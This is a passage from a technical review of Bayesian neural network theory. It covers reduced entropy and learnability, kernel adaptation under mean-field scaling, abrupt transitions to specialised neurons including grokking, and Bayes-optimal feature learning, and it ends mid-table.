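minus the log prior mass of sufficiently accurate networks, per neuron. Vaintrob and Hänni write $s_\infty$ for its large-width limit (strictly, the limit superior).

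In the one-input linear network at $\gamma=1$, with a target of 1 and an accuracy of $\varepsilon=0.01$, the output must lie between 0.9 and 1.1. The most probable value in that range is 0.9, so the limit is $I(0.9)\approx0.32$ nats per neuron when $s=1$ and $I(9)\approx7.4$ when $s=0.1$. The limit would be zero for $\gamma<1$ and infinite for $\gamma>1$, so only mean-field scaling ($\gamma=1$) gives a useful measure of complexity per neuron.

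Reduced entropy also shows why the amount of data needed might not depend on width. The earlier bound on the number of examples was $P\gtrsim-2\kappa\log p_0(S)/k$, where $k$ is the prior's average squared error per example. When $S$ is the set of accurate networks and $\kappa=\kappa_0/N$, the width cancels and the bound becomes $P\gtrsim2\kappa_0s_N/k$. If $\kappa_0=k=1$, a target with a reduced entropy of 50 nats needs at least 100 examples, whether the network has a thousand neurons or a million. This condition is only necessary, but Vaintrob and Hänni prove that it is also sufficient up to polynomial factors.

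### Learnability at finite and infinite width

Their theorem covers families of target functions on $d$ binary inputs, each equal to $\pm1$, with output values between $-1$ and 1. "Polynomial" means at most some fixed power of $d$. For networks of a fixed depth with mean-field scaling, these statements are equivalent:

- At infinite width, the posterior trained on polynomially many random examples has an average error $L$ that goes to zero as $d$ grows.
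- The same is true at some polynomial width.
- Some network of polynomial width, with weights of polynomial size, computes the target with an error that goes to zero.
- The reduced entropy of the target is polynomial.

If a small network can represent the target, the mean-field posterior can learn it from a manageable amount of data. This posterior has a noise variance proportional to $1/N$, with a polynomial bound on how small $\kappa_0$ has to be for each training example.

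Fixed kernels do not have this property. Consider the parity of $k$ chosen inputs out of $d$, which is their product when each input is $\pm 1$. The kernel of an infinitely wide fully connected network treats all inputs alike, so every parity of $k$ inputs has the same eigenvalue. The eigenvalues sum to at most 1 if the activations are at most 1 in size. With $d=20$ and $k=10$ there are 184,756 such parities, so each eigenvalue is below $1/184{,}756$, and kernel regression needs roughly that many examples to learn one of them. A network with around ten hidden neurons can compute the same function, because the parity depends only on the sum of the ten inputs. When $k$ grows with $d$, the number of parities grows faster than any polynomial in $d$.

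The theorem is about the number of examples, not computing time, so it does not show that Langevin sampling or gradient descent reaches the posterior in a reasonable number of steps.

### From a wide network to a narrow one

The first half of the proof turns an infinitely wide network with low reduced entropy into a network of polynomial width. Sampling enough neurons would approximate the average if they came independently from a known distribution. But the data have shaped this distribution, and the data's influence could in principle be spread thinly over a huge number of directions.

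Vaintrob and Hänni rule this out by splitting each layer's kernel into eigenvectors. They call the directions with eigenvalues above a cutoff $\lambda_0$ active and the others lazy. Since the eigenvalues sum to at most 1, at most $1/\lambda_0$ directions are active. They then sample a polynomial number of neurons, keep their active parts, and redraw their lazy parts from the prior.

Redrawing causes little error because lazy directions have little prior variance. If the data multiply a Gaussian density of variance $\lambda$ by $e^{cv}$, the mean of $v$ moves by $c\lambda$, or $c\sqrt\lambda$ standard deviations. More generally, for any quantity that depends on a neuron's values at $p$ inputs and changes by no more than those values do, the redrawing error is at most $p\,c\sqrt{\lambda_0}$, where $\lambda_0$ is the variance cutoff and $c$ is the average strength with which the data act on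 the lazy directions. Low reduced entropy keeps $c$ polynomial. A cutoff of $\lambda_0=0.0001$ leaves at most 10,000 active directions and makes $\sqrt{\lambda_0}$ equal to 0.01.

Deleting the lazy part would not work at $\gamma=1$, because random variation changes the average output of a nonlinear neuron. For example, adding Gaussian noise of variance 1 to an input of 1 lowers erf's average output from 0.84 to 0.59. The narrow network therefore needs noise with the right distribution, but it does not have to be the original noise. At $\gamma>1$ the lazy part is too small to matter, so the proof is easier.

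The resulting network matches the wide one at all $2^d$ inputs, not just on average. An infinitely wide network has too many weights for a standard counting argument, but the argument does apply to a network with polynomially many bounded weights. Polynomially many examples are therefore enough to make the smaller network's training error close to its error on all inputs. The same is true of the wide network, because it has the same outputs.

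### From a narrow network to a wide one

For the converse, Vaintrob and Hänni start from an accurate network with $M$ neurons per layer and show that a much wider one can approximate it with a small penalty per neuron. They divide each wide layer into $M$ groups and make every neuron in a group a near-copy of one original neuron.

Fixing all $N$ incoming weights of a neuron in a deep layer would make the prior probability far too small, but only the $M$ group averages of these weights have to be right. Neurons in the same group have almost equal activations, so weights that sum to zero within a group have almost no effect and can stay at their prior distribution. Counting the first layer and the readout as well, each neuron position has about $d+M+1$ constrained numbers. Confining one of them to within a hundredth of a prior standard deviation of its target lowers the log prior probability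 by about 4.8 nats if the target is near zero, and by more if it is large. The total decrease per neuron therefore depends on $M$ and $d$ but not on $N$, and the reduced entropy is polynomial.

The same construction shows that learnability implies low reduced entropy. A network can memorise $P$ training examples with a number of neurons proportional to $P$. Copying that network into a wider one limits the posterior's relative entropy to a polynomial number of nats per neuron. Given this bound, if accurate networks make up a sizeable share of the posterior, their prior mass cannot be too small.

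### Assumptions and dependence on depth

The proof requires a bounded, non-polynomial activation function with a limited slope, so it covers tanh but not ReLU. The inputs are uniformly random binary vectors and the labels have no errors. Vaintrob and Hänni rely on earlier work for the existence of the mean-field limit. They leave widths between polynomial and infinite to a companion paper.

Depth is the most serious limitation. Each layer can multiply the approximation error by a polynomial factor, so the exponents in the bounds grow in proportion to depth. If each layer contributed a factor of $d^2$, for example, the bound at $d=20$ would be 160,000 for two layers and about $10^{26}$ for ten. The result is still polynomial for any fixed depth, but it gives no practical guarantee for a deep network. Vaintrob and Hänni do not claim that the constants are useful even for shallow networks.

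### Rate functions for outputs and kernels

Reduced entropy assigns one number to a target. Large-deviation theory assigns a cost to every possible set of outputs. Let $h$ be a vector of outputs on a fixed set of inputs. Under the mean-field prior, the probability of outputs close to $h$ falls roughly like $e^{-NI_{\text{prior}}(h)}$. Papagiannouli and colleagues multiply the loss by $N$, which corresponds to $\kappa_0=1$, and prove that the posterior rate is the prior rate plus the loss:

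$$I_{\text{post}}(h)=\frac12\sum_\mu\bigl(h(x_\mu)-y_\mu\bigr)^2+\min_K\Bigl\{\frac12h^\top K^{-1}h+J(K)\Bigr\}+\text{constant}.$$

The minimisation over $K$ extends the one-input network's kernel calculation to many inputs, with $J(K)$ penalising changes to the kernel. In a deep network, $J$ is the sum of these penalties over the layers. The most probable outputs minimise the whole expression, so the data determine the predictions and the kernel jointly.

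Minimising over the outputs first leaves

$$J(K)+\frac12y^\top(K+I)^{-1}y$$

as the cost of a kernel on the training inputs. This resembles the free energy $F(Q)$ of the linear network in the proportional regime, but $K$ is now a whole matrix, and the log-determinant has disappeared because it does not grow with $N$ when the dataset is fixed.

The prior's kernel $K_0$ minimises $J$, so a small change away from it has no first-order effect on $J$. If any label is nonzero, the data-fit term does change at first order, so the posterior's kernel differs from the prior's. The slope of the data-fit term is $-\tfrac12bb^\top$, where $b=(K+I)^{-1}y$ is the vector of errors $y-f$. Making two examples more similar therefore improves the fit if their errors have the same sign and worsens it if the signs differ.

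Papagiannouli and colleagues computed these rates for networks with one hidden layer, trained on six points of a step function from 0 to 1. The selected kernel differed from the prior kernel at every output value they examined. They then sampled the posterior of a ReLU network with 128 neurons at a test input of 5, which they chose because the theories' predictions differed more there.

| | Mean output | Standard deviation |
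|---|---|---|
| Mean-field scaling, loss multiplied by $N$ | 1.94 | 0.19 |
| Standard scaling | 1.88 | 1.98 |

The mean-field samples clustered around the predicted output, but this is only modest evidence for the effect of kernel selection. The change of scaling alone would reduce the standard deviation by a factor of $\sqrt{128}\approx11.3$, and the observed factor is 10.6. The remaining difference is a shift of 0.06 in the mean. The step function equals 1 at the test input, so both networks extrapolate badly, and the mean-field samples vary much less around their wrong value.

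### Rescaling and directional change

If the whole kernel matrix adapts to the labels, it seems odd that a single factor $Q$ predicts the errors of many networks so well, including one under mean-field scaling. The linear case shows how both can be true. There, the price of a kernel is $J(K)=\frac12\bigl[\operatorname{tr}(K_0^{-1}K)-\ln\det(K_0^{-1}K)-P\bigr]$, the matrix version of $\tfrac12(k-1-\log k)$. Setting the slope of the total cost to zero gives $K^{-1}=K_0^{-1}-bb^\top$, or

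$$K=K_0+Q\,(K_0b)(K_0b)^\top,\qquad Q=\frac{1}{1-b^\top K_0b}.$$

The kernel changes only along $K_0b$, the pattern the network has learned. The mean prediction is $Kb$, which multiplies out to $QK_0b$. The rescaled kernel $QK_0$ gives exactly the same prediction, and the same holds at new inputs. *A Unified Approach to Feature Learning in Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Rubin, Ringel and colleagues, also derives rescaling and adaptation from one large-deviation argument.

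For a concrete case, take two training inputs with $K_0$ equal to the identity matrix, labels $1$ and $-1$, and $\kappa_0=1$. Then $Q\approx1.48$.

| | Kernel entries: diagonal, off-diagonal | Mean outputs | $N\times$ output variance along $(1,-1)$ | $N\times$ output variance along $(1,1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed kernel | 1, 0 | $\pm0.50$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Rescaled kernel | 1.48, 0 | $\pm0.60$ | 0.60 | 0.60 |
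| Adapted kernel, with fluctuations | 1.24, −0.24 | $\pm0.60$ | 0.74 | 0.60 |

After training, the hidden layer represents the two examples as dissimilar. A rescaled kernel gives the right mean outputs but does not reproduce this dissimilarity. It also leaves out the variance that comes from the factor $Q$, which differs slightly between sampled networks. These differences make the learned pattern stronger or weaker and add variance only along that pattern.

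*From Kernels to Features* (Rubin, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory that covers standard scaling, mean-field scaling and the range between them. (Its $\gamma$ is the exponent of the readout variance, so its values of 1 and 2 correspond to $1/2$ and 1 here.) The theory solves for the average error on each training example instead of a single factor $Q$. Replacing the errors by their averages is enough under mean-field scaling, because output fluctuations shrink with width, but the theory needs a further correction under standard scaling, where the fluctuations stay large.

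They compared the theory with sampled networks of 100 neurons, trained on 80 examples of a linearly separable task with 200 input coordinates. Under mean-field scaling, the theory accurately predicted the average errors at individual training points and 1,000 test points, while the fixed kernel did not. Networks with erf neurons gave similar results. Under standard scaling, the predictions of the fixed, rescaled and adaptive kernels differed only slightly.

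The adaptive and rescaling theories predict the same average output for a linear network, but the output covariance can distinguish them. Under mean-field scaling, Rubin, Fischer and colleagues find that the covariance changes along the directions relevant to the task, which only the adaptive theory predicts.

In nonlinear networks, the average predictions differ too. When many neurons align with a useful direction of the input, the kernel also makes other functions of that direction easier to learn, which a uniform rescaling cannot do. The adaptive theory correctly predicts that the number of examples needed can grow more slowly than with a fixed kernel. However, the theory is computationally demanding because it has one unknown for each training example.

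A stronger readout prior can increase feature learning in all hidden layers, including those before the last. *Critical feature learning in deep neural networks* (2024) reports that scaling down only the output of a network with three hidden layers made the kernels of all three adapt more. A smaller output leaves a larger error, and that error influences every layer.

### When a stronger prior predicts worse

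Lauditi, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2025) found in *Adaptive kernel predictors from feature-learning infinite limits of neural networks* that adaptive kernels had a lower test loss than fixed kernels on benchmark datasets. This does not mean that the strongest prior is best, because the network may hardly fit the labels if the prior variance shrinks and the noise variance does not. The learnability theorem cannot be used to rank the scalings at a particular dataset size, because it ignores polynomial factors.

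Even with a good fit, the best penalty depends on the task. Suppose there are 100 features, each with its own group of neurons, and the data determine each coefficient with a Gaussian error of variance 1. As in the two limits of the linear network, a fixed kernel scales all the estimates by the same factor, whereas norm minimisation moves each one a fixed distance towards zero. The table compares the expected total squared error when one coefficient is 10 and the others are zero, and when all 100 are 1.

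| | One large coefficient | 100 small coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates left unchanged | 100 | 100 |
| Multiplied by 0.5 | 50 | 50 |
| Moved 2 towards zero | 6 | 91 |

Norm minimisation is much better when the target depends on one feature and much worse when it depends on all of them equally. Subtracting less helps in the second case, but even the best amount, about 0.75, gives an error of 70. A factor of 0.5 is the best uniform shrinkage for both targets.

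Real tasks can contain both kinds of structure. Dmitry and Lauren describe handwritten digit recognition as close to a Gaussian process, and modular addition (adding two numbers and keeping the remainder) as a mean-field problem. They also argue that it makes little sense to ask which regime a real network belongs to, because the regimes are properties of infinite-width limits, and different mechanisms in one finite network can resemble different limits.

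## Sudden transitions from prior-like to specialised neurons

The free energy of the one-input linear network has a single minimum, which moves smoothly as the data, the noise or the prior changes. The free energy of a nonlinear network can have two minima. In one, the neurons stay close to their prior distribution, so the relative entropy is small but the errors are large. In the other, some neurons align with a feature of the task. This alignment improves the fit but is very rare under the prior. More data, less noise or a weaker prior can bring the free energy of the second minimum below that of the first, at which point the typical network changes abruptly.

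### First-order and continuous transitions

The earlier example of two families of solutions shows why the change can be sharp. Family A fits the data better, but family B has more prior mass. With $c$ times the original data, the odds of A against B are $e^{8c-15}$, so A's share of the posterior rises from 1% to 99% as $c$ goes from 1.30 to 2.45. If all the energies and log prior masses are ten times larger, as they might be in a larger network, the same rise happens between 1.82 and 1.93, and it becomes a discontinuous jump in the limit of infinite size.

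This kind of transition is first-order, meaning that the posterior moves from one minimum to another and both minima exist before and after the move. In a continuous transition, the original minimum becomes unstable and the new state grows out of it. Two simple free energies illustrate the difference. Let $m$ be the alignment of a neuron with a feature, and let $r$ be a coefficient that falls as the influence of the data grows.

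- With $F=rm^2+m^4$, the minimum stays at $m=0$ until $r$ reaches zero. Below that, $m=\pm\sqrt{-r/2}$, which starts from zero.
- With $F=rm^2-2m^4+m^6$, the states $m=0$ and $m=\pm1$ have equal free energy at $r=1$, and the alignment jumps from 0 to 1 there. The aligned minimum already exists at $r=4/3$, and the unaligned one survives until $r=0$. Anywhere in between, a sampler can sit in the wrong minimum for a long time.

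Whether the transition is continuous or a jump depends on how quickly the fit improves as a neuron aligns. The prior's penalty on a small alignment $m$ is proportional to $m^2$. If the improvement in fit is also proportional to $m^2$, it can outweigh the penalty even at very small $m$, and the transition can be continuous. If the improvement grows like $m^4$ or faster, the penalty is always larger near $m = 0$. A better state can then appear only at a finite distance from $m = 0$, so the transition has to be a jump.

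### A self-consistency equation for alignment

Göring and colleagues turn this competition into an equation for a network with one hidden layer. They replace the influence of the other neurons on each neuron with its average, which makes the neurons independent draws from one distribution. Suppose the target $y$ has an average square of 1 and the network's average output is $m\,y$, so $m$ is the fraction of the target that the network has learned. Let $J(w)$ be the average of $\phi(w\cdot x)\,y(x)$ over the inputs, which measures how well a neuron matches the target, and let $V(w)$ be the neuron's average squared activation. Göring and colleagues average the squared error over examples, so the relevant noise level is $\tau=\kappa/P$.

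For given hidden weights, the readout weight $a$ then has a Gaussian distribution with mean

$$\langle a\rangle_w=\frac{(1-m)\,J(w)/(\tau N^{\gamma})}{1/\sigma_a^2+V(w)/(\tau N^{2\gamma})}.$$

Each of the $N$ neurons contributes $aJ(w)/N^\gamma$ to $m$, and adding them up gives

$$m=(1-m)\,\frac{N^{1-2\gamma}}{\tau}\left\langle\frac{J(w)^2}{1/\sigma_a^2+V(w)/(\tau N^{2\gamma})}\right\rangle_{m}.$$

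The average on the right is over hidden weights, whose distribution depends on $m$. In the infinite-width limit with standard scaling, the hidden weights keep their prior distribution and the $V$ term vanishes, so $m=\lambda/(\lambda+\tau/\sigma_a^2)$, where $\lambda$ is the prior average of $J^2$. This is kernel regression, and $m$ rises smoothly as the noise falls. At finite width, the data make weights with a large $J^2$ more probable, which raises the average, and this feedback can drive $m$ up suddenly.

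### The critical noise

Göring and colleagues derive the critical noise for a ReLU network with unlimited data that learns the parity of $k$ inputs. They consider a neuron with weight $b$ on each relevant input and zero on the others. Then $J=J_kb$ and $V=V_kb^2$, where $J_4=-1/4$ and $V_4=2$, for example. For small $b$ and $m=0$, the negative log probability of $b$ is, up to a constant,

$$\frac{b^2}{2}\left[\frac{dk}{\sigma_w^2}+\frac{\sigma_a^2V_k}{\tau N^{2\gamma}}-\frac{\sigma_a^2J_k^2}{\tau^2N^{2\gamma}}\right].$$

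The first term is the prior's penalty, the second comes from the neuron's own activity, and the third is the improvement from matching the target. When the bracket turns negative, zero alignment becomes unstable. If $dk$ is large, this happens near

$$\tau_c\approx\frac{|J_k|\,\sigma_a\sigma_w}{N^\gamma\sqrt{dk}}.$$

Strengthening the prior on either layer or widening the network therefore lowers the critical noise. With $k=4$, $d=35$, $N=512$, standard scaling and $\sigma_a=\sigma_w=1$, the critical noise is about 0.0009.

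In this calculation, the alignment grows continuously from zero only because the irrelevant weights are set to exactly zero, which ignores their entropy. If these 31 weights keep their prior spread, a small $b$ changes $J$ only in proportion to $b^4$, because the parity depends on all four relevant inputs together. The improvement in fit then grows like $b^8$ and the penalty like $b^2$, which implies a jump in the alignment.

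The critical number of examples has no comparable formula, so Göring and colleagues solve their equations numerically on each training set. They hold $\tau$ fixed as $P$ grows, so extra examples help only by weakening chance correlations between activations and labels. With few examples, many wrong directions match the labels about as well as the right one.

### The parity test

To test the theory, Göring and colleagues trained ReLU networks of 512 neurons on the parity of 4 inputs out of 35. They used standard scaling, between 10 and 10,000 examples, up to 7.5 million Langevin steps, and three runs per setting. At $\tau=0.000025$, $m$ was close to zero until a transition between 100 and 1,000 examples, after which it rose abruptly. The infinite-width theory predicts a smooth rise. After the transition, only 9 of the 512 neurons correlated strongly with the target, and these had much larger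 weights on the four relevant inputs than on the rest.

The averaged theory roughly predicts where learning starts, but it greatly underestimates the gains that follow. Göring and colleagues trace the underestimate to the assumption that every neuron responds to the same average influence. In the sampled network, a few neurons align strongly and reduce the error, which weakens the pull on the others. All the neurons in the averaged theory move slightly towards the target, and none specialises enough.

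Their repair gives each input $j$ its own learned prior variance, shared by all the neurons. In a wide network, this variance is close to the average of $w_j^2$ under the current solution. Suppose the average squared weight on a relevant input grows from $1/35$ to 1. A weight of 1 on that input has a penalty of 17.5 nats under the original prior but only about 0.5 under the learned one, so other neurons can use the same input more easily. Göring and colleagues prove that the critical noise then scales like $1/\sqrt k$ instead of $1/\sqrt{dk}$, if the relevant inputs already have somewhat larger weights than the others. In the example above, learned variances of 1 on the relevant inputs would raise the critical value from 0.0009 to about 0.005.

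The repaired theory closely matches both the position and the sharpness of the transition across noise levels and dataset sizes. It also reproduces the less obvious effect that moderate noise reduces the number of examples needed. However, the sampled networks have a fixed prior, so the learned variances are only a substitute for the interactions between neurons that the theory leaves out. The two test tasks, the parity and a polynomial that depends on 2 of 18 inputs, also suit the repair. Separate variances would not help with a feature spread evenly over all the inputs.

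### Grokking as a first-order transition

Grokking is a sudden improvement on test data long after a network has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues described it in 2022 in networks that learned simple arithmetic. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, connect it with a first-order transition in the posterior. One of their two tasks is modular addition, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by a prime number $M$. The network has one hidden layer, and each neuron squares its input.

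The symmetry of the task lets them treat each frequency in a neuron's weights separately. Let $A$ and $B$ be the squared strengths of one frequency in the weights for the first and the second number, and let $e$ be the fraction of the target that the network has not yet learned. The negative log posterior for that frequency is

$$M\Bigl[\tfrac12(A+B)-u\,e^2AB+\tfrac g6(A^3+B^3)\Bigr],\qquad u=\frac{2\sigma_a^2M^2}{N\kappa^2}.$$

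The improvement in fit is a product because a neuron helps only if it responds to both numbers at the same frequency. The last term is an extra penalty of strength $g$ on large weights. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel add it to the usual Gaussian prior and choose it to keep the frequencies separate. When $A$ and $B$ are near zero, the prior's penalty is linear in them while the improvement is quadratic, so the transition is first-order.

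At the minima $A=B$, and the specialised minimum is as low as the one at zero when

$$u\,e^2=\sqrt{4g/3}.$$

Before the transition, $e$ is close to 1, so this condition gives the critical value of $u$. Stronger regularisation delays specialisation. Halving the readout's prior variance halves $u$, and making the extra weight penalty four times stronger doubles the critical value. Halving the noise variance $\kappa$ quadruples $u$, so specialisation happens sooner.

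Once some neurons specialise, they reduce the error $e$, so specialising the rest would improve the fit less. The two minima therefore stay equally deep over a range of noise values. In this mixed phase, a growing share of the neurons specialises as the noise falls. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel compare this to vapour condensing into droplets. Although each neuron jumps between minima, the network's output changes gradually. In their numerical solution with $M=401$ and $N=1{,}000$, the mixed phase begins at $\kappa\approx0.227$ and ends at about 0.175, and the error falls by about 30% over this range. Below 0.175, nearly all the neurons' weights are in the specialised minimum.

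This calculation has no memorising phase, because the training set is the complete addition table and there are no other examples to test on. Before the transition, the network has learned almost nothing. The theory still explains why a network with prior-like neurons would generalise badly from part of the table. The kernel of such a network gives equal weight to all $(M-1)^2$ pairs of nonzero frequencies, but the task uses only $M-1$ of them, so kernel regression needs a number of examples comparable to the whole table. *Why Do You Grok?* (Mohamadi et al.) proves a similar limit for early training by gradient descent, while a fixed kernel still approximately describes the network. It also shows that networks with zero training loss and bounded weights can generalise from substantially fewer examples. In the paper's experiments, the networks left the kernel regime only after they had overfitted,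 which is consistent with memorising first and specialising later.

Training may not find the specialised state even when that state has the lower free energy. With the parameters of the numerical example ($M=401$, $g=0.0001$), the barrier between the minima at the start of the mixed phase is more than 10,000 nats, so Langevin noise would practically never carry a neuron across it. The barrier is smaller at lower noise. The equilibrium theory gives the noise level at which specialised neurons become probable, but not how long a network takes to produce them.

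### Sampling experiments with a cubic target

The second task has a separate test set and is easier to compare with sampled networks. The target depends on one direction of the input and is the sum of a linear part and a cubic part. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel trained 200 erf networks, each with 700 neurons and 150 input coordinates, on 3,000 examples, and repeated the experiment at other sizes. The cubic part began to appear at a noise variance of about 0.18, as the theory predicts, and the change was sharper in larger networks. Just past the transition, the distribution of the neurons' weights had its main peak around zero alignment and extra peaks near $\pm1$.

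A fixed kernel would need about half a million examples to learn the cubic part, because it gives equal weight to every cubic polynomial of the inputs. The sampled networks needed about 100 times fewer. The linear part of the target is easy to learn, and neurons can use it to align with the relevant direction. Their nonlinear response then lets the network learn the cubic part as well.

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel observed delayed generalisation in a separate run with only 600 examples and a larger cubic part. They crossed the transition by reducing the width from 2,800 to 700, which strengthens the data's influence on each neuron. At width 700, the test loss stayed flat for a long time and then dropped sharply. This is direct evidence that delayed generalisation and the change in the weight distribution can occur together, but it comes from one kind of task.

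### The alignment bound

Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel ask how many examples a network needs before it can learn a target at all. They measure learning by the alignment

$$A_f=\frac{\langle f,y\rangle}{\langle y,y\rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote the average product over test inputs. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average squared test error is at least $\langle y,y\rangle(1-A_f)^2$, so an alignment near 1 is necessary for a small error, though not sufficient.

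Let $k$ again be the average squared error per training example under the prior. For networks with an alignment of at least $A$, where $A$ is close to 1, the earlier lower bound on the number of examples becomes

$$P\gtrsim-\frac{2\kappa}{k}\log p_0(A_f\ge A).$$

The Chernoff inequality bounds the prior probability in terms of the average of $e^{tA_f}$, for any positive $t$:

$$p_0(A_f\ge A)\le e^{-tA}\,\bigl\langle e^{tA_f}\bigr\rangle_{p_0}.$$

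Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel call the negative logarithm of the smallest such bound the "energy", although it is entropic in this report's terminology. The data-fit energy enters the bound on $P$ only through $k$.

### Three neuron patterns

The exact prior probability is hard to compute, so Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel estimate how it scales by comparing a few ways in which a random network could come to match the target. Each neuron follows one of three patterns:

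- It keeps the Gaussian distribution that the layer below gives it, with no feature learning of its own.
- It stays Gaussian with mean zero, but its activations vary more strongly along one feature.
- It specialises, which means that its activation is centred on a nonzero multiple of one feature.

The pattern with the lowest total penalty gives the estimate. Consider an erf network with one hidden layer and standard scaling that learns the third Hermite polynomial (a cubic) of one direction in a $d$-dimensional input. If no neuron learns features, the penalty is of order $d^3$. Alternatively, $n$ neurons could specialise on the relevant direction. Each hidden weight has a prior variance of order $1/d$, so each specialised neuron adds a penalty of order $d$. The specialised neurons are a fraction $n/N$ of the hidden layer, so the output's prior variance along the target is of order $n/N$,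 and matching the target adds a penalty of order $N/n$. The total is

$$nd+\frac Nn,$$

which is smallest at $n=\sqrt{N/d}$, where it equals $2\sqrt{Nd}$. With $d=50$ and $N=800$, four neurons specialise and the penalty is about 400, compared with 125,000 when no neuron learns features. These numbers leave out constant factors. The fixed kernel has the lower penalty only if $N$ exceeds roughly $d^5$.

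If the width grows in proportion to $d$, the predicted number of examples is proportional to $d$ instead of $d^3$. In the experiments, the number of examples at which the alignment exceeded 0.1 did grow in proportion to $d$, and the number of specialised neurons grew in proportion to $\sqrt{N/d}$. An alignment of 0.1 is far from successful learning, so the first result is better evidence of when learning starts than of when it succeeds.

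A network with two hidden layers of widths $N_1$ and $N_2$ can learn the feature in either layer. Either a few second-layer neurons specialise on the relevant direction, with a penalty of order $\sqrt{N_2d}$, or a few first-layer neurons do so while every second-layer neuron aligns slightly with the target, with a penalty of order $(N_1N_2d)^{1/3}$. Only the latter penalty grows with $N_1$, so widening the first layer should eventually favour specialisation in the second. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel observed this switch when they widened the first layer. The number of specialised first-layer neurons initially grew like $N_1^{1/3}$, then second-layer neurons specialised instead and the first layer moved back towards its prior distribution.

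The same method predicts that an attention layer, which combines information from different positions in a sequence of length $L$, needs a number of examples proportional to $\sqrt{Ld^3}$ to learn a certain cubic target. The measured alignments fell on a single curve when plotted against $P/\sqrt{Ld^3}$. For ReLU networks learning parity, the method predicts that the number of specialised neurons stays finite and that their weights grow instead. This agrees with the small group of strongly aligned neurons in Göring and colleagues' networks.

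These tests support the exponents, but the method does not predict the constant factors. The bound can also be useless under mean-field scaling, because the network may fit the training examples without aligning with the target elsewhere.

### Specialisation under Bayes-optimal learning

When the student's model of the data is exactly right, the posterior mean has the lowest average squared error of any prediction method. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier and colleagues, 2025) analyses this best case for networks whose width is proportional to the input dimension and whose readout weights are all of similar size. *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks* (Nguyen and Barbier, 2026) extends the one-hidden-layer analysis to readout weights of very different sizes. A teacher network with $N$ neurons produces the labels,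 and the student knows everything about the teacher except its hidden weights.

Let $v_i$ be the readout weight of neuron $i$, with $\sum_iv_i^2=1$, and let $q_i$ be the overlap between the teacher's hidden weights for this neuron and those of a network drawn from the posterior. An overlap of 0 means that the student knows nothing about the neuron, and 1 means that it has recovered the weights exactly. Nguyen and Barbier find that $q_i$ is the value of $q$ that maximises

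$$\lambda_i\,g(q)+\bigl[q+\ln(1-q)\bigr],\qquad \lambda_i=\frac{P}{d}\,\frac{v_i^2}{\kappa+\varepsilon}.$$

The first term is energetic, and the term in brackets is entropic. The function $g(q)$ is the average product of a neuron's activations under two sets of weights with overlap $q$, and $\lambda_i$ is a signal-to-noise ratio. The network's remaining error $\varepsilon=\sum_jv_j^2\,[g(1)-g(q_j)]$ acts as extra noise, which links the neurons. The entropic term is about $-q^2/2$ for small $q$ and goes to minus infinity as $q$ approaches 1, because fewer and fewer weight vectors overlap that much with the teacher's.

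Three simple choices of $g$ give three kinds of behaviour as $\lambda$ increases:

| $g(q)$ | Overlap $q$ | Transition |
|---|---|---|
| $q$ | $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ | none |
| $q^2$ | 0 up to $\lambda=0.5$, then $1-1/(2\lambda)$ | continuous |
| $q^3$ | 0 up to $\lambda\approx1.46$, then jumps to about 0.64 | first-order |

Nguyen and Barbier's theory covers activation functions with no second-order Hermite component, including all odd functions, such as tanh. The linear part of such a function does not affect the overlaps in the limit they study. For the remaining part, the lowest power of $q$ in $g$ is $q^3$ or higher, so the transitions are first-order. Other activation functions need not have first-order transitions. In the corresponding single-neuron problem, ReLU has no transition and the absolute value has a continuous one.

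### Learning features one at a time

Neurons with larger readout weights reach the threshold first, so the error falls in a series of steps as the data increase. If $v_i$ is proportional to $i^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>1/2$, the number of recoverable neurons grows like $(P/d)^{1/(2\beta)}$ until the student can recover all of them. Throughout, the error is of order $d/P$ times this number. For $\beta=1$, quadrupling the data doubles the number of recoverable neurons and halves the error. Once all the neurons are above the threshold, the error falls like $1/P$.

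If the readout weights are all equal, so that $v_i^2=1/N$, the neurons all have the same threshold, of order $Nd$ examples. This is comparable to the number of weights in the network. It also agrees with Baglioni and colleagues, who suspect that networks under standard scaling need about that much data before their kernels change shape. Nguyen and Barbier find that in a network with two hidden layers, nothing is learnable until the number of examples is of order $d$ times the width of the first layer. The first layer and the most important features of the second then become learnable in a single jump.

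The derivation is heuristic. Nguyen and Barbier tested it on a teacher with 100 neurons and 200 input coordinates, and the predicted overlaps and errors agreed well with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. However, the sampler started with the teacher's own weights for all the neurons that should be recoverable according to the theory. The comparison therefore confirms that the specialised state has the predicted properties, but not that it contains most of the posterior mass or that a sampler could find it from a random start.

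### States that trap algorithms

The specialised state can be very hard to find even when there is enough data for it. When $g(q)=q^3$, the entropic penalty near zero is about $q^2/2$ and the improvement in fit is only $\lambda q^3$, so zero overlap remains a local optimum however large $\lambda$ is. A student that starts with no information about a neuron gains nothing from a small overlap, even when a large one would be far better. Nguyen and Barbier note that this case is equivalent to recovering a hidden direction from a noisy three-dimensional array of numbers, for which known efficient algorithms need a much stronger signal than the theoretical minimum. Barbier and colleagues' 2025 analysis also finds suboptimal solutions that attract training algorithms when specialisation would be optimal.

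Ordinary training nevertheless came close to the optimum when Nguyen and Barbier trained students with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent, on a teacher with 100 neurons and $\beta=1$. When the students' width was close to the predicted number of recoverable neurons, their errors fell at nearly the optimal rates as the amount of data grew. Wider students did worse because they fitted noise in directions that the data could not determine. With the largest datasets, about 5% of the teacher's neurons, those with the smallest readout weights, remained unlearned although they were recoverable in theory. The cause could be a higher threshold for efficient algorithms, or just the learning rate and length of training. The experiments did not vary these two settings enough to tell.

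## How the posterior spreads over redundant weights

In the parity experiment, only 9 of 512 neurons aligned strongly with the target, so most of the weights had little effect on the learned function. Even the weights that matter can usually change together without changing the function. How the posterior divides its probability among weight settings that give the same function depends on the network's symmetries and on which of those symmetries the prior shares.

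### Symmetries of the network and the prior

| Change to the weights | Networks whose function stays the same | Gaussian prior density |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation: swap two neurons in a layer, with all their weights | all fully connected networks | unchanged |
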